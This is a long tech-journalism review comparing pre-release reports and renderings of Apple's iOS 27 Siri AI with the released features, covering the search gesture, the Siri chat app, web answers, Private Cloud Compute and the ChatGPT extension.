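Apple introduced Notification Center with iOS 5 in 2011, hence Hall's "15 years of muscle memory". Cult of Mac's *iOS 27 just broke your oldest iPhone habit* warned that people probably wouldn't notice the change until it was too late and complained that iOS 27 "doesn't even ask nicely first".

The complaint that Apple doesn't ask first is a little unfair, since nothing changes until the user turns on Siri AI. But the warning has some merit, because someone who agrees to try a better assistant may not expect that to change the swipe they use for notifications.

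People do relearn gestures, as they did when Control Center moved in 2017, but it can take a while. Hall wrote about the change on 10 June and was "still adjusting" on 1 October, almost four months later. Engadget's reviewer, who found three gestures along one edge a little crowded, hoped in July that muscle memory would "eventually kick in".

The gesture also has supporters. Jain counted it among his most-used features after a week and said it might bring him back to the iPhone. The lack of a way to open Spotlight inside apps had bothered MacStories' reviewer for years. iPhone Life pointed out that typing lets people use Siri where they can't speak aloud.

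But these supporters are not typical iPhone owners. Jain had left the iPhone for Android because of iOS 26, so he may have had less of a habit to break. MacStories' reviewer already liked Spotlight enough to miss it. Someone who checks notifications all day but never searches their phone gets much less from the change.

The case for search in every app also doesn't settle which gesture should have the centre. Apple could have put Search or Ask in the top-left corner and left notifications in the middle, and Jain and MacStories' reviewer would still have had nearly everything they praised. The top-left corner is the hardest part of the screen to reach for someone holding a large phone in the right hand, and Apple has put notifications there even though many people probably open them more often than Search or Ask. Without usage figures this is only a guess, but it is a better objection than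 that people are used to the old gesture, and a setting to swap the two would address it.

### What matched and what differed

| Drawn or reported in May | Verdict | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Swipe from the top centre opens the field in any app | matched | needs a Dynamic Island on the iPhone, and Siri AI turned on |
| Field takes typing or speech | matched | MacRumors' guide describes both |
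| "Search or Ask" label | matched | Apple writes "Search or ask" |
| Launching apps from the field | matched | Spotlight and Siri share it |
| Frequent apps, recent searches, weather and shortcuts around the field | cannot be checked | Apple has settings for suggested apps and recent searches, but reviewers did not describe the panel's layout |
| Notification Center opens only from the top left | matched | true only with Siri AI on |

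Nothing about the gesture clearly differed from the May coverage. The closest to a miss is the condition Hall found, because readers of that coverage could reasonably have expected the notification swipe to change on every iPhone with iOS 27.

The notification change was also the main new fact about the gesture on 28 May, since the swipe and the field's name were already public. The change was easy to predict because Gurman had reported on 12 May that Search or Ask would take the top centre, and with Control Center on the right, only the left corner of the top edge remained for Notification Center. The arrangement of suggestions around the field would have been a better test of the drawing's accuracy, but published descriptions don't specify it.

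## The Siri chatbot app: conversations, history and file uploads

Before iOS 27, Siri did not save its answers, so iPhone users could not look them up later. Bloomberg's renderings showed an app that would save conversations, and Apple released one. *iOS 27 adds an all-new app to your iPhone’s Home Screen* (Miller, 2026) reports that the app comes preinstalled and is the first separate Siri app for iPhone. Users can continue conversations in the app that they began on an answer card.

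### The app as Bloomberg drew it

One of Bloomberg's renderings showed the dark conversation screen, with an "Ask Siri" field and microphone and paperclip icons. Another showed past conversations, either as a list or as what MacRumors called "bubbles".

The word "bubbles" is a little misleading. MacRumors (2026) described a grid of rectangles in its summary of Bloomberg's 12 May report, and a few days before the keynote MacRumors' *What to Expect From WWDC 2026* (2026) described cards, each with a summary of a conversation. The bubbles, rectangles and cards are probably all the same design. The actual bubbles were the messages inside a conversation, which MacRumors expected to look like those in iMessage.

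The reporting around the pictures also described features that a still image can't show. Siri would suggest things to ask based on the user's earlier conversations. Users could also choose whether the app opened to a grid of those conversations, according to Cult of Mac.

### Why people compared it to ChatGPT

MacRumors wrote that the app would work much like OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Like the app in Bloomberg's renderings, those chatbots have a text field, a voice mode, an attachment button and a list of past conversations that users can reopen.

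One reader of the 28 May report complained that the iPhone was getting bloated, with asking, searching "and now a chat box".

Apple had argued against this kind of product. According to The Shortcut's *Apple's big Siri AI revamp in iOS 27 gets detailed*, Apple had told the technology site Tom's Guide that it did not want to push people into "some chat experience" whenever they needed something done. The Shortcut thought the new Siri would be just such a chat experience.

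This is only partly fair. Apple had objected to making people go to a chat window before they could get anything done, and in iOS 27 they can ask Siri to move a meeting or find a message without leaving the app they are using. On 8 June, Apple described the Siri app more modestly, as somewhere to "revisit a past conversation or kick off a new one". Still, by putting a chat app on the Home Screen, Apple dropped its resistance to having a chatbot, even though it kept its principle that Siri should work everywhere.

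### The controls in the finished design

The two most detailed guides to the app date from the test period. Intriago's *Siri App* (2026) described it step by step in July, and Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27* followed in late August, about two weeks before the release. Apple could still have changed something after that, but a redesign so late would have been unusual.

The app's main page shows past conversations. An icon of a sheet of paper with a pencil starts a new conversation, and a search button finds old ones. A menu in the upper right corner switches between a list and a grid of cards, as in Bloomberg's renderings. In July the list was the default. MacRumors' guide to Siri AI says the app has a "card-style interface", so Apple may have changed the default during testing, or the guide may be describing the grid.

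Users can pin a conversation to the top of the list by swiping left on it. By August they could also press and hold it to pin, rename or delete it. The May coverage that quoted Bloomberg mentioned searching old conversations but not pinning or renaming them.

The paperclip is the first clear error in the renderings. In the released design, users add attachments with a "+" button instead. Bloomberg's 12 May report had mentioned a "+" button in the app, but it may have been for starting a new chat, which the paper-and-pencil icon now does.

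The paperclip was one of the better tests of the drawing's accuracy, and it was wrong, but how much that matters depends on where it came from. If Bloomberg saw it in a test version, its reporting was accurate and Apple changed the icon later, which Gurman had warned readers could happen. But an illustrator who knew only that the app accepted files might well have chosen a paperclip, because it is the standard symbol for an attachment.

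The microphone is harder to confirm because neither guide describes a microphone icon in the app, though users can talk to Siri. Intriago presents the app mainly as a way to type when speaking aloud isn't possible.

Apple syncs conversations through iCloud, so a user can start one on a Mac and continue it on an iPhone, iPad, Apple Watch or Vision Pro. The 28 May report mentioned the app only for the iPhone, iPad and Mac. Syncing is less useful in the European Union, where Siri AI works on Macs but not on iPhones, so users can't continue a Mac conversation on their phone.

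### What users can attach, and what Siri does with it

Descriptions of the "+" button are vague about file types. Engadget says it accepts an image or a document, and Miller mentions photos and files. Before the keynote, MacRumors listed images, PDFs and "other documents". Images and documents therefore work, and PDFs very probably do too, since users would have complained if they didn't. It is unclear whether Siri accepts spreadsheets, audio recordings or video, and Engadget gives no file size limit.

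Siri can analyse an attached document and look up related information on the web, according to MacRumors' guide. The guide also gives sample requests for onscreen awareness, where the document is already open on screen, such as asking whether a document looks correct, what a chart shows or what a menu says in translation. Siri should be able to handle the same requests for an attached copy, though the guide doesn't say so.

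Attachments are less important in the Siri app than in most chatbots because Siri can search the user's files, messages and email. MacRumors gives the example of asking Siri to find the lease that a landlord emailed last month. With a chatbot that can't access the user's email, the user would have to find, save and upload the lease before asking about it. The "+" button is mainly useful for what Siri can't find, such as a document in an app that doesn't share its contents with Spotlight, or for showing Siri which of several similar files the user means.

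### Is the app always dark?

MacRumors made two different claims about colour before the keynote. On 28 May it wrote that the app was dark "by default", which suggests it could have a light version, but on 2 June MacRumors (2026) wrote that the new Siri interface had "no light mode available".

The second claim may not have been about the app. MacRumors repeated it in its preview of the conference when describing the new Siri's general design, and described the app separately without mentioning colour. The claim fits what reviewers saw of the search interface at the top of the screen, which Moren still described as a black bubble in September.

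For the app, the best-known evidence against the claim is the name of an image file. 9to5Mac illustrated Miller's 13 June article about the app with a picture whose file name ends in "light", four days after putting one ending in "dark" at the top of another Siri article. The names suggest that 9to5Mac had two versions of a Siri picture. They could be screenshots in light mode and dark mode, but they could just as well be versions of a promotional graphic. Both date from the first week of testing.

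The guides by Intriago and Engadget don't mention a light or dark setting. Most of Apple's own apps follow the phone's setting, so the Siri app likely has a light version too, but the released app's colour is unconfirmed. Anyone with a supported iPhone could check by switching it to light mode and opening the app.

### How long Siri keeps a conversation

Gurman reported the deletion settings in a mid-May newsletter, before Bloomberg published its renderings of the app. He wrote that users would be able to set their chats to delete automatically, and that Apple wanted to market privacy as an advantage over its rivals, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27* (2026). Cult of Mac said the options were to keep chats for 30 days, one year or forever, and compared them with those in the Messages app.

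The released software has the same three options, under Keep Conversations in the Siri section of Settings. Apple set the default to forever, which fits poorly with its privacy pitch. Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts* describes being impressed by the developer test version at first, then opening the history and finding "late-night curiosities", half-finished thoughts and drafts of text messages, all in chronological order and synced to every device. The article calls this a "permanent digital diary" and recommends choosing a shorter period.

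The article's complaint about "data bloat" is weak, because text conversations take up very little space. Its point about health is better. People ask assistants about symptoms that they wouldn't mention to anyone, and over several years those questions add up to a detailed record. Someone who never opens the Siri app may not know that the record exists, because it also includes requests made elsewhere on the phone.

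Keeping everything does at least prevent users from losing conversations automatically. When Intriago deleted conversations in July, the app didn't ask for confirmation and had no recently deleted folder to recover them from. If Apple had made 30 days the default, some users would have permanently lost a travel plan or a recipe without choosing to. Apple could have avoided both problems by asking people how long to keep conversations when they first turned on Siri AI.

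Engadget found that Siri's history leaves out some short requests, such as setting a timer or playing a song. Intriago had written in July that the app records "any request or conversation", and Tom's Guide also said that it saves everything by default. Engadget's account is probably right, since it is later than Intriago's and more specific. The exception makes sense because few people want to reread a request for a timer. It is less clear which other short requests Siri leaves out, and some short requests can be sensitive.

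Siri can still look up a subject after the user deletes a conversation about it. If the conversation was about a hotel booking, for example, the confirmation email is still on the phone, and Siri can find it again.

Gurman had also reported that Apple would put "tighter limits" on memory, meaning what Siri can carry over from one conversation to the next and for how long. Memory is separate from the history that users see. A chatbot can remember that someone is vegetarian after they delete the conversation where they said so, or forget it while the conversation is still on the screen. The Keep Conversations setting confirms Gurman's report about history, but it isn't evidence of what Siri remembers.

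### The break reminders in the test version

The day after the keynote, Mendes (2026) reported in *Siri AI might display break reminders in long conversations* that iOS 27's code contained references to a feature in which Siri might suggest a break after an especially long conversation. Bloomberg's report was not known to have mentioned this feature. Siri would also point out that it is not human, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Siri AI soll bei langen Gesprächen an Pausen erinnern*.

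Mendes linked the reminders to a wider worry about people who become very attached to chatbots or talk to them for hours as if to a person. In extreme cases, which the press has called "chatbot psychosis", users have developed delusions or an existing mental illness has worsened.

Outlets disagreed about how unusual Apple's plan to encourage breaks was. Pritchard (2026), in *Siri AI may actively encourage users to take a break from it*, contrasted Siri with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which don't encourage breaks, according to the answers they gave him. Mendes wrote that ChatGPT can already show break reminders. Mendes is more likely to be right, because a chatbot is a poor source of information about its own app. The company can program the app to show a reminder without giving the underlying model any information about it.

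It is unclear whether Apple ever turned the reminders on. Chawake (2026), in *Siri AI could tell you to take a break*, was as cautious as Mendes, writing only that Siri "might" show them. Code in a test version shows that Apple was working on the feature, but companies often leave such code unused. Engadget's August guide doesn't mention the reminders, but its author may not have talked to Siri long enough to see one.

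### How good a chatbot is it?

Reviewers liked the new Siri more as an assistant than as a chatbot. After a month with the test version, Christoffel was satisfied on all the main points (*iOS 27's new Siri delivers in every single way I'd hoped for*, 2026). The app also came first in 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 adds three new iPhone features I've been really loving*. In July, Engadget called Siri AI "practical but plain". When the Wall Street Journal reviewed the finished software, MacDailyNews' headline (*WSJ*, 2026) praised Siri for seeing the screen, searching photos and getting "real work done", none of which requires a chat app.

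The harshest verdicts came from MacStories, whose writers use the most advanced models every day. In September, Viticci rated Siri's models below those of the four leading American AI companies. After Apple published details of its daily limits on Siri AI in November, a post on MacStories' *Posts tagged with "Siri AI"* page called it funny to ration models that were "quite bad" compared with any other frontier model.

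Yet in July, MacStories had predicted that Siri's new chatbot abilities would be a serious threat to OpenAI. The two views are compatible because Siri doesn't have to be the better chatbot to threaten OpenAI. Millions of people ask ChatGPT for recipes, explanations and help with emails. A weaker model may be good enough for these tasks, particularly if it is already on the phone and can read the user's messages. Viticci had difficulty with more advanced work because he found it hard to give up his habits from using AI agents, and MacStories expected other heavy users to have the same problem.

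One reader of MacRumors' guide asked Siri and Gemini the same questions and found the answers equally good, although Gemini was much better at generating images. The reader didn't publish the questions, and similar answers are unsurprising because Apple built its models with Gemini technology. The reader also praised Siri for answering in a sentence, without flattery or attempts to prolong the chat. That suits someone who wants a fact, but may be too brief for someone thinking through a decision. That person can switch the app to ChatGPT (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*).

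### What matched and what differed

| Drawn or reported before the keynote | Verdict | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, preinstalled Siri app | matched | also on the iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and Vision Pro |
| Dark interface | cannot be checked | the guides do not describe the app on a phone in light mode |
| "Ask Siri" field at the bottom | cannot be checked | users can type in the app, but the guides do not give the field's label or position |
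| Microphone icon | cannot be checked | Siri accepts speech, but the guides do not describe the icon |
| Paperclip icon | differed | the app has a "+" button |
| Attaching images and documents | matched | the "+" button accepts both |
| Past conversations as a list or blocks | matched | a menu switches between a list and a grid of cards |
| Searching past conversations | matched | search button on the main page |
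| Syncing through iCloud | matched | on by default |
| Deletion after 30 days, one year or never | matched | the same three options, with "forever" as the default |
| Choice of opening screen | cannot be checked | the guides do not mention such a setting |
| Suggested questions | cannot be checked | the guides do not mention them |

Most of the details that matched were ones Gurman had also described in words, such as the deletion settings and the grid of past chats. The details that depended most on the drawing were less reliable. The paperclip was wrong, and the microphone and dark background remain unconfirmed.

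## AI web search and the models behind it

The old Siri often answered factual questions with a list of links. According to the 28 May article, iPhone users would be able to search the web from the Search or Ask field with a new Apple system "which competes with tools like Perplexity" (quoted by 9to5Mac). Perplexity is a search service that writes answers and cites the pages it used.

When a search returns a list of links, the user chooses a page and reads it. A service like Perplexity finds the pages itself and passes their text to a language model, which writes a reply. This is quicker, and it suits a voice assistant because a list of links is tedious to listen to. But the user sees one account instead of several, and has to open a page to check whether the model misread it.

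### The "answer engine" reported in 2025

Bloomberg's *Apple Planning AI Web Search Tool for Siri to Rival OpenAI* (2025) had already reported in September 2025 that Apple was working on the system, a search tool for Siri known internally as World Knowledge Answers. Some executives called it an "answer engine". Apple was aiming for a release in spring 2026 and had discussed adding the tool to Spotlight and Safari later.

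Fortune (2025) compared Apple's planned search tool to ChatGPT and to the AI summaries in Google's search results. It noted that analysts were urging Apple to make bold acquisitions, while Apple was developing its own search. MacRumors' *LLM Siri With 'World Knowledge' Search Feature Coming in Early 2026* (2025) reported that Apple had also considered a chatbot-like app for search.

Bloomberg had reported that Apple aimed to release the new Siri in the spring, but Apple released it in September 2026. Apple carried out the reported plan for Spotlight by merging it with Siri.

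### What Apple calls "broad world knowledge"

On 8 June Apple said Siri AI could get current information from the web "on virtually any topic" and write an answer from it. Its examples were the next solar eclipse and a musician's next concert in town. The MacRumors guide lists more, including a sports score, a hardware shop's opening hours and the difference between pine warblers and goldfinches. A language model could probably answer the bird question from its training alone, but it has to look up the score.

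Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told journalists after the keynote that answers about current events come from World Knowledge Service, which Apple had been building for several years. He said Apple does not use Google Search as the foundation, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). The service's name is so close to "World Knowledge Answers" that Bloomberg's sources in 2025 almost certainly knew about the project. It is less clear how much of the web the service covers or how often Apple updates it.

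### How a request travels

The system orchestrator, which gives Siri access to the Spotlight index and the tools inside apps, also chooses a model for each request. The choice depends on how complex the request is and how much personal information it needs.

Apple describes five models. AFM stands for Apple Foundation Model.

| Model | Where it runs | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | on the device | general tasks |
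| AFM 3 Core Advanced | on some newer devices, such as the iPhone 17 Pro | expressive voices, more accurate dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | servers with Apple chips | server requests that need a fast reply |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | servers with Apple chips | creating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres | complex reasoning, tasks that require several tools |

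AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Core Advanced has 20 billion, too many to keep in a phone's working memory. Apple stores the model in the phone's slower flash memory and loads only the parts used for each request, so 1 to 4 billion parameters are active at a time. Many large models select new parts for every word or fragment of a word. Flash memory is too slow for that, so Core Advanced selects parts once per request and changes them only occasionally.

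In one Android Authority test, Siri searched the tester's messages and email for the name of a restaurant, then checked the web and reported that the restaurant would be open the next day. Siri needed one request, whereas Gemini took five minutes of back-and-forth.

Users can't see which model wrote the reply. TechRadar's *I compared Siri AI to Gemini on Android* describes being puzzled at first that Siri had no option to choose one. Viticci lists Cloud Pro and World Knowledge among the additions to the Use Model action in Apple's Shortcuts app, so people who build their own automations seem to get more control.

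### Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers

Requests too hard for the phone go to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for running AI requests on servers without storing users' data or exposing it to Apple. The Spotlight index stays on the phone, but data in it may still be sent to the servers, since Apple's promise not to keep personal data there implies that some requests include such data.

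Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements for the system. The servers must not keep data after replying, and technical barriers rather than company policy must enforce this. No employee may have special access to a running server. An attacker must not be able to single out one person's data. Outside researchers must be able to check all of this.

Until 2026 the system ran only on Apple's own servers. For Cloud Pro, Apple extended it to Google Cloud and so had to protect data on another company's hardware. Apple keeps a tamper-evident record of every Google machine in the system, and Apple devices send requests only to software Apple has cryptographically approved.

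NVIDIA has confirmed that its Blackwell chips support some of the new features. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) confirmed for Google that the two companies built the platform together. These statements establish who supplies what, but all three companies have an interest in calling the result private. Apple has promised to publish the software and give researchers access to live servers, and their findings will be better evidence of whether it is private. Apple said it would phase in the full protections on Google Cloud over the summer, so the first testers did not have all of them.

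### What Google supplied

Google (2026) and Apple announced in a joint statement on 12 January that Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" under a multi-year collaboration. The statement gives no price. The figure of around $1 billion a year, which MacRumors and Stuff repeated, comes only from press reports.

In June, MacRumors published two headlines a day apart that seem to conflict. The first was *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (2026), and the second article said that Apple's models contained "none" of Google's Gemini assistant. Federighi's "none" referred to the products that Google offers its own customers, including the Gemini app and the models behind it. Apple could have used Gemini to make its own models without adopting any of these products.

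Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice-president for AI, explained that Apple trained its models on its own mix of data and then refined them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". This is distillation, in which one model learns from the answers of a stronger one. The new model can pick up the stronger model's habits even though it doesn't contain that model. In July, MacStories thought it recognised one of Gemini's habits when Siri cut short a list of overdue reminders, apologised, and then cut the list short again.

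According to MacRumors, Subramanya's explanation covered the four models that run on Apple chips. The origin of Cloud Pro is less clear, because Subramanya said only that its quality was "similar to Gemini frontier models". Apple writes that all its models "shared a common initial foundation", but doesn't say whether that foundation was a Gemini model. Cloud Pro could be a modified Gemini or a separate model that learned from one.

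Siri's hardest questions go to a model that Apple runs on Google's hardware with software that Apple controls. Techlicious's statement that they can go to Google's Gemini is misleading, regardless of which model Apple's was derived from.

### How good are the answers?

The old Siri set a low standard. In January 2025, a tester asked it who had won each Super Bowl. It wrongly credited the Philadelphia Eagles with 33 wins, when the team had won only one, according to MacRumors' *Siri Gives Eagles 33 False Super Bowl Wins in Basic Knowledge Test* (2025). For one game, Siri offered to pass the question to ChatGPT, which answered correctly.

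Apple's own tests show a large improvement in its models. Its graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud's replies on 64.7% of prompts and the 2025 server model's on 8.7%, and presumably had no preference on the rest. For AFM 3 Core, the figures were 45.6% and 23.3%. Cloud Pro scored roughly 10% higher than AFM 3 Cloud for overall satisfaction with text replies.

The graders worked for Apple and compared its models only with each other, so these figures don't show how Siri compares with ChatGPT or Gemini. Apple also published results for dictation and Siri's voices, but not for Siri's web answers.

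Viticci wrote in September that Apple's models were "vastly behind" the best ones on benchmarks. As evidence he linked to a Reddit post whose title gave Apple's cloud model a score of only 62. In that passage he doesn't name the test or explain how it was run, so the score adds little to his own experience with the models.

Other published comparisons test different qualities. Stuff asked Siri and Gemini the same questions, which ChatGPT had written to test reasoning, memory, honesty and creativity. Good answers to those questions wouldn't show that an assistant can find a concert date.

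In June, Cult of Mac asked the test version of Siri where the singer Alice Merton was playing live. Siri replied that she had no upcoming dates in the United States and had last toured Europe in March, but her website listed a festival in Germany on 23 June. ChatGPT also missed the festival. Siri's reply may have been true, but it answered a narrower question than the tester had asked. A list of links would probably have led the tester to the festival date on Merton's website.

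In July, a MacStories reviewer typed a request to Siri for Phoebe Bridgers' latest single, and Siri named an EP from two years earlier. When the reviewer asked aloud, Siri answered correctly. The correct information was evidently available, so the fault was probably in how Siri handled the typed request.

Siri sometimes gave no answer. In *Siri AI broken*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a tester reported getting the error "Uh oh, something went wrong" when asking for the date of the next Friday the 13th. MacStories often saw the same message, particularly when Siri took longer to process a request.

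These faults appeared in test versions, but some remained after the release. In November, Persaud (2026) wrote in *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI* that Siri sometimes fell silent after a question, often enough "to be a trend". Persaud still ranked it below Gemini but said it was "getting there". Moren found the finished software impressive at times but warned of misunderstandings and hallucinations (made-up facts).

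By contrast, the Techlicious reviewer had not caught the test version making anything up, and liked that Siri admitted when it couldn't find something. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because people mostly ask an assistant about things they don't know, so they can easily miss a plausible invention.

Sources would help users catch such mistakes, but in July MacStories found that the Siri app's Sources panel sometimes opened empty. Whether Apple fixed this before the release is unconfirmed, and a user who hears the answer through AirPods won't see the panel anyway.

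In *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, Christoffel (2026) reports that the journalist David Pogue tried 125 requests and was impressed. One person's list is better evidence of the range of things Siri can do than of how often it is wrong. A better test would be to ask Siri and its rivals, on the same day, several hundred factual questions with known answers and count the errors.

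### Weaker models with better access

Viticci could not see Siri replacing ChatGPT "for anything beyond a simple knowledge query", but a great deal of what people ask is that simple. *The New Siri AI*, a blog post from the test period, describes turning to Siri first for trivia because it was good enough and quicker to open than ChatGPT or a web search.

In July, MacStories judged Apple's models worse than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model free ChatGPT users had at the time. It still expected Siri's access to the phone to win over casual users, but warned against assuming that ordinary people wouldn't notice the difference in quality.

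Siri's access to personal data is an advantage only if it works, and in July it barely did. Personal context had "literally never worked" for MacStories' reviewer. Siri failed to find the dates of the previous summer's break in an old email, but ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's tool for longer tasks, found them in a minute, which also shows that Siri isn't the only assistant that can search a person's email.

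The argument was stronger by the autumn, when Siri answered a question that it could not have answered from public web pages. Persaud had a holiday booking open on the screen and asked about getting to the resort from the airport. Siri found a group chat message in which a friend had confirmed that the transfer was free.

Siri's access to personal data matters much less for a pure web question. A user's messages don't help Siri find out who won a match, so the answer depends mostly on the quality of the search and the model, and Siri's main advantage is convenience. Viticci's criticism of the models therefore applies more strongly to the web search in Bloomberg's report than to Siri as a whole.

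### What matched and what differed

The claims about web search rested on Gurman's text rather than on the renderings. A rendering of an answer card could show that Siri replies in sentences instead of links, but not whether the information came from Apple's search system or Google's, which model wrote the reply, or where that model ran. Nor could it show whether Siri's answers were true, since an illustrator can type a correct answer into any card.

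| Reported before the keynote | Verdict | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Siri writes answers from the web | matched | Apple announced it on 8 June |
| The search system is Apple's own | matched | Federighi named the World Knowledge Service and ruled out Google Search |
| Web search from Search or Ask | matched | Siri and Spotlight share the field |
| Competes with tools like Perplexity | matched | it does the same job, though not necessarily as well |
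| Release in spring 2026 | differed | Apple released it on 14 September |
| Gemini agreement costs about $1 billion a year | cannot be checked | the joint statement gives no price |

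## The menu for sending a question to ChatGPT or another assistant

Someone who doesn't like Siri's answer can send the question to another company's chatbot. Bloomberg's rendering of the Search or Ask panel shows a drop-down menu for this, with the choices Ask, Siri and ChatGPT. Gurman wrote in the article, as quoted by 9to5Mac, that a button would open a menu of outside services. He added that Apple had tested Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude internally, both for Siri and for other AI features.

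The only outside service in the drawn menu was ChatGPT, which already worked with Siri. Gurman's text also mentioned Gemini and Claude, but only as tests. So far, what Apple has released matches the picture more closely than the text.

### How Siri already used ChatGPT

Siri has been able to pass questions to ChatGPT since iOS 18.2, released in December 2024, if the user turns on the ChatGPT extension. According to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, a request that mentions ChatGPT, such as "Ask ChatGPT to write a poem", goes straight there. Otherwise, Siri offers to send the question if the software determines that ChatGPT might have a useful answer. Users can turn off this confirmation so that Siri sends such questions without asking.

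ChatGPT was therefore mainly a backup for questions Siri couldn't handle. It could also write in Writing Tools, Apple's feature for composing and rewriting text, and make pictures in Image Playground, Apple's image generator.

### What Extensions would add

Bloomberg reported in March that Apple would offer other chatbots the same link to Siri. People with the Claude or Gemini app on their iPhone could send it questions through Siri and choose their services under "Extensions" in Settings, according to MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri* (2026). MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026) summarises a later Bloomberg report that users could also make an outside service the default for Writing Tools and Image Playground.

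Shortly before the keynote, MacRumors wrote that Apple would provide download links for chatbot apps and a section of the App Store for them. Outside chatbots would also have different voices from Siri's, so users could hear which one was answering.

Gurman had also shared a message from test versions of iOS 27 that described extensions as a way to use "generative AI capabilities from installed apps on demand", according to iDrop News' *iOS 27 May Let You Choose Your Own ‘Siri Replacement’*. He reported that Apple would keep the ChatGPT integration as one of several extensions, though some analysts had expected it to fade once Siri improved.

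### Gemini inside Siri, ChatGPT beside it

On the day Bloomberg published the renderings, a MacRumors reader who had thought Gemini was running the new Siri asked "why is ChatGPT still there". The comment got 13 votes.

The name "Gemini" can cause confusion because it refers to both a family of Google models and Google's public chatbot. Apple used the models' answers to train its own models, which write Siri's replies. ChatGPT is a separate service, run by OpenAI, and receives a question only if the user sends it there. A better Siri gives people less reason to use ChatGPT, but it doesn't replace the option to send ChatGPT a question.

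If Apple adds Gemini to the menu, the names will become even more confusing, because users could choose between Siri, which Google's technology helped to build, and Google's own chatbot. The two would still differ, because Siri can search the user's messages and act in apps under Apple's privacy terms, while the chatbot would work under Google's terms.

Journalists' shorthand adds to the problem. Biswas, in *I tried using ChatGPT inside the new Siri AI app*, calls the assistant "Gemini-powered Siri", which could suggest that Google receives every question. But Apple devices send requests only to software that Apple has signed, even in Google's data centres, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026).

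### Where a question goes, and whose terms apply

| Who answers | Where the question goes | Whose terms apply |
|---|---|---|
| Siri AI | the phone, or Private Cloud Compute | Apple's |
| ChatGPT, user not signed in | OpenAI | limits that Apple publishes for OpenAI |
| ChatGPT, user signed in | OpenAI | OpenAI's, plus the user's account settings |
| Gemini or Claude | not available through Siri | presumably Google's or Anthropic's |

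If a user asks ChatGPT through Siri for help with a letter to a landlord, OpenAI receives the request and any attachments, such as the lease. Apple says OpenAI also receives the time zone, country, device type, language and the feature in use. Apple hides the phone's IP address but passes on a general location, partly to help OpenAI prevent fraud.

If the user hasn't signed in to a ChatGPT account, OpenAI must not train its models on a request or any attachments, and must not store them unless the law requires it. If the user has signed in, OpenAI may log the request and attachments and use them for training, depending on the account's settings. Subscribers have to sign in to use their paid features, so they give up the stricter protection when they use them.

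Apple itself counts requests to ChatGPT and records their approximate size. A request made through Siri also falls under Siri's own terms. The February 2026 version of Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* allowed Apple to keep transcripts for up to two years, under a random identifier that it does not link to the user's account. Apple wrote those terms before it announced Siri AI, so they reliably describe only the older Siri.

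The same document makes users subject to another company's terms when Siri uses that company's service, which would presumably include Gemini and Claude. But the protection for people without an account consists of limits on OpenAI, so Apple would need similar commitments from Google and Anthropic to offer it for their chatbots.

### From the keynote to the test versions

Apple did not go into detail about Extensions in its keynote. Tom's Guide's *7 things the leaks got wrong about Apple’s WWDC 2026 keynote* lists the feature, and Pritchard (2026) asked in *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance* what had happened to it.

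Part of this menu was in the test software. Mendes's *Siri AI app on iOS 27 lets users easily switch*, published on 24 June, describes how to reach ChatGPT in the Siri app. The user holds a finger on the text field and taps "Ask…", and a pop-up offers Siri and ChatGPT. All three words in Bloomberg's drawing appear, but "Ask" opens the list of the other two instead of being a choice alongside them.

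Neither assistant has access to the user's conversations with the other, so someone who asks Siri about a hotel booking and then asks ChatGPT what to pack "for it" will have to explain the trip again.

When Biswas used the menu to switch to ChatGPT in an August test version, the label in the text field changed from "Ask Siri" to "Ask ChatGPT", so the user can see which assistant will receive the next message. The "Ask Siri" label matches the one in Bloomberg's rendering of the app, at least in that test version.

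The label matters because the app doesn't always keep using the assistant the user chose. Biswas asked ChatGPT "Is it the Siri app?" and got a reply from Siri. A request to "Switch to ChatGPT" opened the separate ChatGPT app instead of changing the assistant in the conversation. An unexpected return to Siri is annoying but does little harm to privacy, since the question goes to Apple, whereas an unexpected switch to ChatGPT would send it to a company the user hadn't chosen.

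The app also switched back to Siri whenever Biswas started a new conversation, left one and returned, or reopened the app. In June, Mendes was unsure whether this was a bug. It was still happening in August, which suggests that Apple intended it, though neither writer found an explanation.

Biswas's questions to ChatGPT were also missing from the ChatGPT app's history, even after Biswas signed in. Apple and OpenAI both present saved history as a benefit of signing in, so this may have been a fault in the test version. If the fault remained in the release, users would accept OpenAI's terms without getting one of the main things they signed in for.

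### What the released version offers

In the released software, people with Siri AI open the Siri settings, tap Set Up Extensions, choose ChatGPT and turn on Use Extension. Apple has kept the plural name "Extensions" from Bloomberg's reports, but as of October, its iOS 27 user guide gave instructions for only one outside service.

The way Siri uses ChatGPT has changed more than the list of services has. With Siri AI, users must explicitly ask for ChatGPT before Siri sends it a prompt, photo or file, and they can't turn this requirement off, according to OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence*. People who still use Siri Classic can let it send questions automatically. ChatGPT no longer seems to be Siri's automatic backup. That is better for privacy, but OpenAI probably gets fewer questions because many people will never think to ask for ChatGPT by name.

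Hidden code suggests that Apple has prepared to support more services. On the day of the release, MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) reported that a researcher known as "pdfu" had found a mechanism called Model Delegation, which lets Claude appear as a Siri extension, as ChatGPT does. TechSpot's *A hidden feature suggests Apple might let you replace Siri* (2026) described a settings area for choosing the model behind writing tools and image generation.

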